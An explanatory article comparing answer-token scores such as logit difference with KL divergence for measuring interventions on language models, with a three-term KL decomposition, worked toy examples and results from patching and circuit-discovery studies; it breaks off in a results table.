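# Answer-token scores and full-distribution divergence as measures of interventions on language models

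## What is measured when a language model is changed on purpose?

An intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to its internal activations or weights. Researchers intervene to find out how a model produces some behaviour, or to alter that behaviour. In both cases, they score the effect by comparing the model's output before and after the change. Answer-token scores use only a few tokens that the experimenter picked in advance, usually one right answer and one wrong one. Full-distribution divergences compare the probabilities of every token the model could produce next. Both take little compute, but the same change can look small by one measure and large by the other.

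### Tokens, logits and the next-token distribution

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that remains a common test subject, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which together form the next-token distribution. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so every probability is positive and they add up to one.

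*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, as *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so only the differences between logits carry information. A token's probability depends on the logits of all the other tokens. If the logit of "your" rose by 1 in the toy example, the probability of "all" would fall from 0.44 to about 0.35, even though the logit of "all" and its logit lead over "the" would stay the same.

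To write text, the model needs a rule for picking one token from the distribution. It then appends that token to the context and computes a new distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same model with the same context always produces the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, while plain sampling produces strange sentences because there are so many odd, improbable tokens that the model picks one fairly often. Under greedy decoding, a change to the model shows up in the text only if it changes which token is most probable at some step, even if it shifts a lot of probability between tokens.

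### The indirect-object sentence

A large share of the work on interventions uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right next token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, predicts the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the experimenter can vary the names, places, objects and sentence template in a controlled way.

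Wang and colleagues scored the unmodified GPT-2 small in two ways over 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 in logits. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, so about half of the probability, on average, went to other tokens. Some of that is harmless, since a sentence about giving a book can also continue with "the" or "his". A score that compares only the two names leaves out the probability on every other token.

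Even plain accuracy depends on which tokens the answer is compared with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% for the same model, well below 99.3%. The difference in prompts may explain some of the gap, but so may the criterion for success, because "Mary" can score higher than "John" and still score lower than a third token.

### Four kinds of intervention

The language models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feedforward block (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. Weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same for every input.

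Ablation switches off a component to see what the model does without it. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of inputs, which keeps information that is constant across those inputs (that the output is a name) and removes information that varies (which name). When Wang and colleagues ablated the "name mover" heads, which copy a name such as "Mary" to the end of the sentence, they found that backup heads took over part of the copying.

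Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version with three runs. The clean run processes the original sentence and stores its activations. The corrupted run processes a variant in which Mary gives the book, so the right answer becomes "John". The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the output moves back towards "Mary", that component carries information the model uses to choose the name.

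Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. The later layers then process the shifted state (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while the model continued "I hate you because". With this vector added, the model wrote a declaration of love instead of an insult.

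Model editing changes a model's weights, usually to replace a fact, so the change persists across every later prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which alters the weights of a single feedforward layer. In their example, the edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

Patching is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) observes that ablating a component disturbs everything it contributes, including information about the language of the text and the kind of answer the sentence calls for. Patching tests only the difference between two prompts, so its result depends on which words the experimenter changed and does not measure the role of features the prompts share.

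### Answer-token scores

The answer set is the few tokens an experimenter chooses to score. In the running example, it contains "Mary" and "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is positive when the model gives "Mary", the correct name, a higher probability than "John". In patching studies, researchers usually rescale the difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes this recovered fraction as standard practice.

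The logit difference is deliberately narrow. Zhang and Nanda describe a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model produce a name but plays no part in choosing between Mary and John, so its effect cancels out in the subtraction. This is the right behaviour for a researcher who wants to find the components that make the choice.

The probability difference subtracts probabilities instead of logits, so it lies between −1 and 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports it alongside the logit difference for cases where a disproportionate share of the probability moves to neighbouring tokens. The probability difference can reflect such a shift because any probability a rival token gains is lost by other tokens, as in the toy example, but it does not show which tokens gained. The measure can also cover more than two tokens. For sentences that call for a year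 later than a given one, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of all the valid later years and subtracts those of the years that are too early.

Accuracy among options measures how often the right option scores highest, regardless of the margin. Multiple-choice tests work this way, with "A" and "B" in place of the names. The main scores that Meng and colleagues designed for edited models also work this way. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. It counts as contained if the old answer remains more probable than the new one for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris should not also place other Seattle landmarks there.

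### Full-distribution divergence

Researchers usually compare whole next-token distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token in the vocabulary, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the changed one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original probabilities. The result, in units called nats, is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation distance, a simpler alternative, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* uses both to check how much one model's outputs differ when different low-level software runs it in training and in use.

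Researchers have to choose which distribution counts as the original. For an ablation or an edit, the natural choice is the unmodified model's distribution on the same prompt. In their patching experiments, Zhang and Nanda instead measure divergence from the clean run, and score a patch by how much it reduces the divergence that the corrupted prompt caused.

KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes the model's output distribution, so it rises whether the model gets better or worse at the task. Heimersheim and Nanda see a use for this, because some components work against the right answer, and a score that rewards only improvement can make an incomplete account of the model look complete. The drawback, they add, is that KL also picks up a lot of variation that the experimenter may not care about.

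### Answers longer than one token

A next-token distribution covers only one position, which is enough for a name such as "Mary" that fits into one token, but not for the many facts that need several. Researchers often handle these with teacher forcing, in which they feed the model a fixed text and score its predictions at each position, regardless of what it would have written itself. Developers train language models in the same way, giving the model the correct preceding words at every step instead of its own guesses.

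*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of models that read values off bar charts, uses teacher forcing to score whole numbers. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate number, then subtracts the wrong number's total from the right number's. The resulting margin is like the logit difference but covers every token in the number, not just the first. Teacher forcing also makes divergence easier to interpret over a passage, because the original and changed models are given the same context at every position. If each model generated its own text, their contexts would differ after the first mismatched token, and later divergence would reflect both the intervention and the different contexts.

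Teacher forcing overestimates how well a model will write on its own, because it replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next, so errors cannot build up. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with letting edited models continue from their own output. Every editing method did worse without teacher forcing, and the weakest methods declined the most.

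The early tokens of an answer can also make the later ones easy to predict. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely almost regardless of the question. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On questions where the model's own reply disagreed with the reference answer, it still ranked 37.6% of the answer tokens first under teacher forcing, though it got none of the complete answers right.

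### What a score can be evidence for

Each of these scores suits some purpose, but problems arise when researchers use a score chosen for one purpose as evidence for another, especially when they take a change in the answer as evidence that nothing else changed. A shift in the logit difference supports the claim that an intervention changed the balance between "Mary" and "John", but it does not rule out off-target effects. These are unintended changes in behaviour, and they can occur anywhere in the vocabulary or on other prompts.

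In a model-editing experiment, Liu and colleagues edited 2,000 facts into a model several times, each time weakening the penalty that protects unrelated knowledge, until it was 10,000 times smaller than at the start. They checked whether the old answer still beat the new one on questions the edits should not have affected, and this score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. Over the same range, the KL divergence from the unedited model rose from 0.015 to 0.552.

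A large divergence also does not establish that the answer changed, because "Mary" may still lead "John" by the same margin while probability moves among other words. A comparison at a single position does not show what happens over a whole reply either. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses judged scores of generated text to find the side effects of steering, and tracks how dozens of behaviours respond as one of them is steered more strongly.

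## How is the margin between two answer tokens related to divergence over all tokens?

The logit difference depends only on how the two answer tokens' combined probability is split between them. KL divergence also depends on changes in that combined probability and in how the remaining probability is split among the other tokens, so it can rise while the logit difference stays the same. These three contributions add up exactly to the KL divergence, so a researcher can compute each one separately.

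### The logit difference as a ratio of probabilities

Suppose that after the indirect-object sentence a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.06, "the" 0.20, "them" 0.10 and "it" 0.04, with nothing left for other tokens. In the softmax formula, every token's probability has the same denominator, which cancels when one probability is divided by another. With z for a token's logit, this leaves

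log [P(Mary) / P(John)] = z(Mary) − z(John)

If "Mary" is ten times as probable as "John", the logit difference is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, convert GPT-2 small's average logit difference of about 3.5 into a probability ratio of about 33 to 1. The logit difference depends only on this ratio, so it would be the same whether the two names had probabilities of 0.66 and 0.02 or 0.0066 and 0.0002.

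Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the difference nor the probabilities. Raising only the two names' logits by the same amount, or changing the logits of other tokens, also leaves the difference alone but does alter the probabilities. If the logit of "the" rises by 3 in the toy distribution, "Mary" falls from 0.60 to 0.12 and "John" from 0.06 to 0.012, but the logit difference is still 2.30. (Multiplying every logit by the same factor does change it, by that factor.)

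The cancellation is useful because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the logit difference is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. A head that always lowers the logit of the repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the difference, whatever the other components contribute. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a single logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

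The logit difference also measures partial effects that a count of changed answers misses. Makelov and colleagues patched one direction in a feedforward layer of GPT-2 small, using sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but the model predicted the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. With a lead of 3.5 logits, the right name is 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and halving that lead still leaves it about 6 times as likely. They argue that three such components together would change the prediction.

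When there are more than two possible answers, researchers have to decide what to subtract from an answer's logit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies a model that expresses its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, such as "Highly likely". Its score is the logit of the phrase the model originally chose minus the mean logit of the nine others. This equals the average of the nine pairwise logit differences, so a phrase with almost no probability counts as much as a likely one. If the logit of one implausible phrase fell by 9, the score would rise by 1 even though the probabilities would barely change.

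*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), a method for editing facts, instead compares the target token with the rest of the vocabulary. It takes the target's logit and subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, which gives log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the target's probability. When the logit of "the" rises by 3 in the toy distribution, this score for "Mary" falls from 0.41 to −1.95. The score detects the loss of probability that the two-name difference misses, but it does not show which tokens gained.

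### Splitting KL divergence into three terms

Let P be the next-token distribution before the intervention and Q the distribution after it. The KL divergence from P to Q is the sum over all tokens t

D(P||Q) = Σ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)]

A token that gains probability contributes a negative amount to the divergence, but the total is never below zero. *Lecture 3* (Rao and Upadhyaya, 2010) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the logs cannot exceed the log of the average.

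Now let A be the answer set. Its answer mass, the total probability of its tokens, is p before the intervention and q after it. Dividing each answer token's probability by the answer mass gives a distribution within A, which adds up to one. For a token in A, the log ratio then separates into two parts:

log [P(t) / Q(t)] = log (p / q) + log [P within A (t) / Q within A (t)]

Tokens outside A separate in the same way, with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. Averaging over all tokens under P gives

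D(P||Q) = d(p||q) + p · D(P within A || Q within A) + (1 − p) · D(P outside A || Q outside A)

where d is the KL divergence between two-outcome distributions:

d(p||q) = p · log (p / q) + (1 − p) · log [(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The formula has three terms. The mass term, d(p||q), measures how much the total probability of the answer set changes. The answer term measures how much the division of that total among the answer tokens changes, and the outside term does the same for all other tokens. The formula is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence, which Rao and Upadhyaya prove in a few lines. One can think of sampling a token as first picking one of the two groups and then picking a token within it.

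When A contains only "Mary" and "John", the logit difference m determines the distribution within A, because Mary's share of the answer mass is 1 / (1 + e^−m). The logit differences before and after the intervention are therefore enough to calculate the divergence within A, but not its weight p, and they contain no information about the mass term or the outside term.

Researchers in knowledge distillation, who train a small "student" model to match the output of a larger "teacher", use a similar split. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2022) derives it for a single correct class, where the answer term is zero because the answer set has only one member. *CAKD* (2024) extends it to a set of classes. *Triage knowledge distillation for speaker verification* (2026), which concerns models that recognise voices, also divides the wrong classes into probable and improbable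 ones. The same division would work for a language model, since the tokens outside the answer set include both likely words such as "the" and thousands of words that make no sense in the sentence.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much each part matters in training. On a standard image-classification test with 100 classes, one student reached 72.50% accuracy without a teacher and 73.63% with the full KL divergence. Its accuracy was 68.63% with only the part about the correct class and 74.26% with only the part about the other classes. These results show that the relative probabilities of wrong answers can hold useful information, which a score based on the right answer alone leaves out. The figures themselves do not carry over to interventions on language models, because they come from training image classifiers.

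A divergence term with a small weight can be large and still add little to the total. Zhao and colleagues note that the more confident the teacher is in the correct class, the less weight the divergence among the other classes has. Likewise, when the names in an answer set A hold 0.99 of the probability, the divergence among the other tokens has a weight of only 0.01. It is therefore useful to report the unweighted divergence outside A as well, as Jeong and colleagues do for edited models, with the edited answer as the excluded token.

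### Three changes to the same distribution

The table shows three changes to the toy distribution. The leak halves the probability of both names and scales up the probabilities of the other tokens so that the total stays at 1. The reshuffle swaps the probabilities of "the" and "it". The reversal moves probability from "Mary" to "John" and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

| | Before | Leak | Reshuffle | Reversal |
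|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| John | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.394 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| them | 0.10 | 0.197 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| it | 0.04 | 0.079 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | −0.18 |
| Probability difference | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Answer mass | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0.227 | 0.258 | 0.308 |
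| Mass term | | 0.227 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer term | | 0 | 0 | 0.308 |
| Outside term | | 0 | 0.258 | 0 |

Neither the leak nor the reshuffle changes the logit difference. After the leak, the most probable token is "the", so a model using greedy decoding would no longer write a name. After the reshuffle, "Mary" is still the most probable token, even though the KL divergence is larger than after the leak. Only the reversal changes the logit difference, and it is the only change that makes the wrong name more probable than the correct one.

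KL divergence detects all three changes, but its values (0.227, 0.258 and 0.308) are close together and do not indicate the kind of change, so they could be mistaken for different strengths of the same effect. The three terms distinguish the changes completely. Real interventions will usually produce a mixture, and the terms then show how much each kind of change contributes.

The ranking of the three changes also depends on the measure. Total variation distance is 0.33 for the leak, 0.30 for the reversal and 0.16 for the reshuffle, so the leak ranks first, but it ranks last by KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability moved. KL divergence also depends on the proportion by which each token's probability changed, and in the reshuffle the probability of "the" fell by four fifths.

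The probability difference falls by half in the leak, to 0.27, which is why *Beyond Patching* recommends it for comparing prompts on which the answer tokens hold very different amounts of probability. This fall is ambiguous, however, because it would also result if the answer mass stayed at 0.66 while "Mary" fell to 0.465 and "John" rose to 0.195. Like the logit difference, the probability difference does not change in the reshuffle.

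Probability leakage is the fall in answer mass, p − q. It is 0.33 for the leak, zero for the other two changes, and negative when an intervention increases the answer mass. The mass term does not show the direction of the change, since a rise in answer mass from 0.66 to 0.906 gives the same 0.227 as the fall from 0.66 to 0.33. A study that reports the mass term should therefore also report the leakage.

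### Size without direction

KL divergence penalises departures from a model's behaviour whether they help or hurt the task, so it suits studies that aim to reproduce that behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit, a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. It removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal increases the KL divergence from the full model by more than a set threshold. An early version maximised the logit difference instead. The known circuit for the indirect-object task has a logit difference of 3.55, but within a single run the candidate circuits ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. A circuit that scores 5.0 prefers the right name more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain. Maximising the logit difference favours such a circuit,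 while KL divergence penalises it for differing from the model. KL divergence can also be used for any next-token prediction, because calculating it doesn't require a right answer.

A patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that pushes the output towards equal probabilities will lower the wrong answer's probability and improve the score. Suppose the clean run gives the toy distribution and the corrupted run gives the same distribution with the two names' probabilities swapped, so that their logit differences are 2.30 and −2.30. A patch that made every token equally likely would bring the corrupted run's logit difference to 0, which counts as recovering half of the model's performance.

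KL divergence from the clean run reveals this if the damage spreads over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the divergence would rise from 1.24 before the patch to about 9.7 after it. But if the patch evened out the probabilities of only the five plausible tokens, the divergence would fall from 1.24 to 0.45, and the damage would look like a partial recovery on this measure too.

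*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) looks for the components through which a steering vector affects whether a model refuses a request. Ordinary KL divergence measures only how far a run has moved from one reference distribution, so the paper adds a relative version, directional KL, that also takes the steered model's distribution into account. The logit difference identified circuits about as well as directional KL, and the paper kept it as the main score. This supports using the logit difference to find the components behind this behaviour, but it does not mean that the two measures agree about side effects.

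The weight p also creates the opposite problem, where KL divergence is small even though the answer changes a lot. Swapping the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" in the toy distribution gives a KL divergence of 1.24. If the names had started at 0.006 and 0.0006, the same swap would give only 0.012. In both cases the logit difference goes from 2.30 to −2.30. When both names are this improbable, the swap would seldom affect the text the model writes, but it could still matter to a researcher studying how the model tells the names apart.

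### KL divergence as a sum of squared margins

For small changes, the two scores are more directly linked. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that KL divergence is then approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. This variance equals the sum, over all pairs of different tokens with each pair counted once, of the squared change in their logit difference multiplied by both tokens' probabilities.

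On this view, the margin between "Mary" and "John" is one of many margins that make up the divergence. Its weight in the toy distribution is 0.60 × 0.06, or 0.036. The margin between "Mary" and "the" has a weight of 0.12, so a small shift in it adds more than three times as much to the divergence as an equal shift in the first margin. Because the change in each margin is squared, the total does not indicate whether a margin grew or shrank.

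Comparing raw logits across the vocabulary is a poor substitute for divergence because it ignores the probability weights. The paper points out that the total squared change in logits counts every pair of tokens equally, and almost all pairs involve implausible tokens. Raising one token's logit and lowering another's by a small amount ε produces a divergence of about ε²/2 if each token has a probability of one half, but almost none if both are very improbable.

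Unlike the three-term split, the approximation is unreliable for changes as large as those in the table. It gives 0.21 for the leak, 0.28 for the reshuffle and 0.19 for the reversal, which understates the reversal by more than a third and makes it the smallest of the three instead of the largest.

### The order of the two distributions

KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. D(P||Q) averages the log ratios using the original probabilities, so it responds most strongly when the intervention suppresses tokens that used to be likely. D(Q||P) uses the new probabilities and responds most strongly when the intervention makes previously unlikely tokens likely. The difference is negligible for the leak (0.227 and 0.226) and zero for the reshuffle, which only exchanges two probabilities. For the reversal, D(P||Q) is 0.308 and D(Q||P) is 0.437, because "John" became six times as likely.

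D(P||Q) and D(Q||P) can differ by much more. If an intervention raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.30 and scales all the others down to make room, D(P||Q) is 0.36 and D(Q||P) is 2.15. If it lowers a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.0001 and scales the others up, the two values swap. D(Q||P) is therefore useful for checking whether an intervention introduces strange new outputs, and D(P||Q) for checking whether the model can still produce what it produced before.

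Divergence can be infinite in one direction even when the logit difference doesn't change. Rao and Upadhyaya consider a distribution restricted to a subset of its outcomes. Restricting the toy model's output to the two names would raise "Mary" to 0.909 and "John" to 0.091, reduce every other token to zero, and leave the logit difference at 2.30. D(Q||P) would be the logarithm of 1/0.66, or 0.416, but D(P||Q) would be infinite because Q gives zero probability to tokens that have nonzero probability under P. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can produce probabilities small enough to make D(P||Q) very large.

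Researchers currently use both directions of divergence, sometimes in the same paper. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) measures off-target effects as the divergence from the unpatched distribution to the patched one. In a separate check on the indirect-object task, it measures the divergence from the patched distribution to that of the clean run. Readers can't compare these values directly because they differ in reference distribution and direction.

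Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it avoids the choice of which distribution to put first in the KL divergence. It is the average of the KL divergences from P and Q to their midpoint distribution, (P + Q)/2, and it never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. In the example where a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.30, it is 0.117.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to compare a model's output with and without information about the user's identity. The researchers chose it because the first token of a culturally specific film title, for example, may be likely in one condition and have almost no probability in the other. In the high-divergence cases they inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. A person could read through that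 many tokens, though an experimenter might not have thought to put them in an answer set.

### Divergence and the change in loss

Another common score is the change in loss on real text. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so if the text continues with token x, the intervention changes the loss by

log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the same log ratio that appears in KL divergence. If the observed tokens were sampled from the original model's distribution P, the average change in loss would equal D(P||Q). Human text follows a different distribution, R, so the average change is D(R||Q) − D(R||P), which can be negative. An intervention that brings the model's predictions closer to human text lowers the loss, but the KL divergence between the original and modified models is still positive.

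The change in loss has a sign, so it can show whether predictions got better or worse, which KL divergence cannot, but gains and losses can also cancel. The leak raises the loss by 0.693 when the next token is one of the names and lowers it by 0.678 when it is one of the others. In a text where half of these continuations are names, the average change would be less than 0.01, while the KL divergence is 0.227 every time. The reshuffle changes the loss by 1.609 in opposite directions for "the" and "it", and does not change the loss on a test set where the next token is always "Mary".

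KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot cancel in this way, but averaging can still hide large changes on a few prompts when the changes on most are small. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* therefore describes a stricter rule alongside the average, in which every prompt must stay within the permitted divergence.

The change in loss also depends only on the probability of the observed token. The leak and the reversal both lower the probability of "Mary" from 0.60 to 0.30, so both raise the loss by 0.693 on a sentence that continues with "Mary". This change doesn't show that the leak made "the" more likely, while the reversal made the wrong name more likely than "Mary".

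## Do the two scores pick out the same components in ablation and patching studies?

In patching experiments on single attention heads, the logit difference and KL divergence usually pick out the same heads as having the largest effects. Their results differ more often for weaker heads and for heads that make the right answer less likely. The differences can grow when an algorithm searches for a whole circuit, because it uses one of the scores to choose what to remove at every step.

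### What each score offers

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tests components one at a time to find those that matter, from confirmatory patching, which tests whether a proposed circuit can do the task. They think the choice of score matters more in exploratory work. Most components supply only part of an answer, so the score needs to detect small effects and change by the same amount for equal contributions. The logit difference comes close to this because it is roughly linear in what components write to the residual stream. The log-probability of the right answer barely rises once that answer's probability is close to 1, no matter how much a component adds to its logit.

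The subtraction also cancels any effect that a component has equally on both names, such as the boost from Zhang and Nanda's hypothetical head. KL divergence can register that head's effect, which matters if researchers want to know why the model produces a name at all.

With more than two answer tokens, this protection works only if both sides of the subtraction have the same total weight. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of the later years and subtract those of the earlier years. If every two-digit ending counts, there are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so a head that added 1 to the logit of every year would raise the score by 9. Subtracting the average logit of the earlier years from that of the later years would remove this effect.

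KL divergence needs no answer set, so researchers can use it even without a particular task. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by how much information pairs of them carry jointly that neither head carries alone. They then switched off more and more heads and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. Switching off the highest-ranked heads first changed the output more than switching heads off in random order.

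That result shows a larger change in behaviour, but it doesn't show a loss of ability, because KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is for better or worse. The researchers also measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Adding noise to the highest-ranked quarter of the heads lowered accuracy more than adding it to random heads. This supports the claim about ability, although adding noise is a different intervention from switching heads off.

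### Single heads in GPT-2 small

Zhang and Nanda compared the scores on the indirect-object task, for which Wang and colleagues had already worked out a circuit of 26 heads by hand. In 500 prompts, they corrupted the second mention of the subject, the "John" who gives the book, either by replacing it with "Mary" (token replacement) or by adding random noise to the name's input vector. They then restored the output of each of the 144 heads from the clean run, one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

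In the known circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads respond to the repetition of a name. S-inhibition heads use this information to keep the name movers from copying the repeated name. Unlike name movers, negative name movers lower the logit of a name, which makes the model worse at the task. The table shows how many heads of each main class the scores detected.

| Corruption and score | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
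|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement, KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under token replacement, the logit difference and KL divergence detected the same seven heads, including both negative name movers, and all seven belong to the known circuit. But both scores missed two of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer, so they can agree on an incomplete list.

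Under noise, the two scores picked out different heads. The logit difference detected eight heads of the known circuit. KL divergence missed three of these, including the only name mover, and marked another head, 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0, counting from zero), as harmful. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name. The logit difference also gave it a negative effect, but too small to count as a detection.

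Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. If the noise disturbs more than the choice of name, KL divergence will also reflect those other changes, because it covers the whole vocabulary. This may be why it gave the odder results.

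### How a low probability hides a harmful head

Scoring by the probability of the right answer failed to detect head 11.10, a negative name mover, because that probability was already close to zero. After token replacement, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head lowers that probability, but it can't go below zero, so it could fall by at most 0.03. The average effect across heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the detection threshold at −0.027. A harmful head therefore had to push the probability of "Mary" below 0.003 to be detected.

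Head 11.10 reduced the probability from 0.03 to about 0.008, a fall of almost three quarters, but its effect of −0.022 still missed the threshold. Under noise, the probability started at 0.13, which left more room to fall, and the same score detected the head.

Zhang and Nanda tested this explanation by replacing all the names in the corrupted prompt with unrelated ones, so that the original correct name had a probability of about 0.0005. The probability score then missed both negative name movers. The logit difference still detected them, because a logit has no lower limit and a head can always lower it further.

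KL divergence has no such floor either, but it can miss the same heads. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda kept the second mention of the subject and replaced the first mention and the indirect object with random names. Both the logit difference and KL divergence now detected all three name movers, but only the logit difference detected the two negative name movers. KL divergence is therefore not always the better score for finding harmful components.

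### Other tasks and other corruptions

The scores also agreed on the strongest heads in two further tasks. In one, a small four-layer model has to supply the next argument name in a docstring, the text in a Python function that describes its arguments. Across 200 prompts with token replacement, the logit difference detected seven combinations of head and token position, and KL divergence detected three of them. Two heads, 3.0 and 3.6, were detected with every score and both kinds of corruption. Earlier work had found that these heads move the argument name to the end of the prompt.

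When token replacement was used on the task of completing a sentence with a later year, both scores identified the same four heads of GPT-2 small as helpful. Earlier studies had found all four by more elaborate methods. Only the logit difference also identified head 10.4 as helpful, and only KL divergence identified head 10.7 as harmful. When noise was used instead, head 6.1 was harmful by the logit difference but helpful by KL divergence.

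Changing the corruption affected which heads were identified more than changing the score did. On the year task, noise and token replacement produced mostly different lists of heads. If a study changes both the score and the corruption, a new list of heads therefore cannot be attributed to the score alone.

Different answer-token scores can also give different results. Zhang and Nanda revisited the claim by Meng and colleagues that a model retrieves a fact while processing the last token of its subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". They restored groups of five neighbouring feedforward blocks in GPT-2 XL at each token. With token replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The claim looks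 well supported when measured by probability, but the logit difference supports it only weakly with token replacement and not at all with noise.

### Searching for a whole circuit

An automated search applies its score thousands of times, so a small bias in the score can accumulate. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, can use KL divergence or a task-specific score. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* compared the two by checking how well the search with each recovered circuits that researchers had already found by hand.

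For each removal threshold, the study recorded the share of the known circuit's connections that the search kept and the share of other connections that it kept by mistake. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. The table gives the areas for ACDC and two other search methods. The task score is the logit difference for the indirect-object and docstring tasks and the probability difference for the year task.

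| Search method | Task | KL divergence | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| ACDC | Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| ACDC | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |
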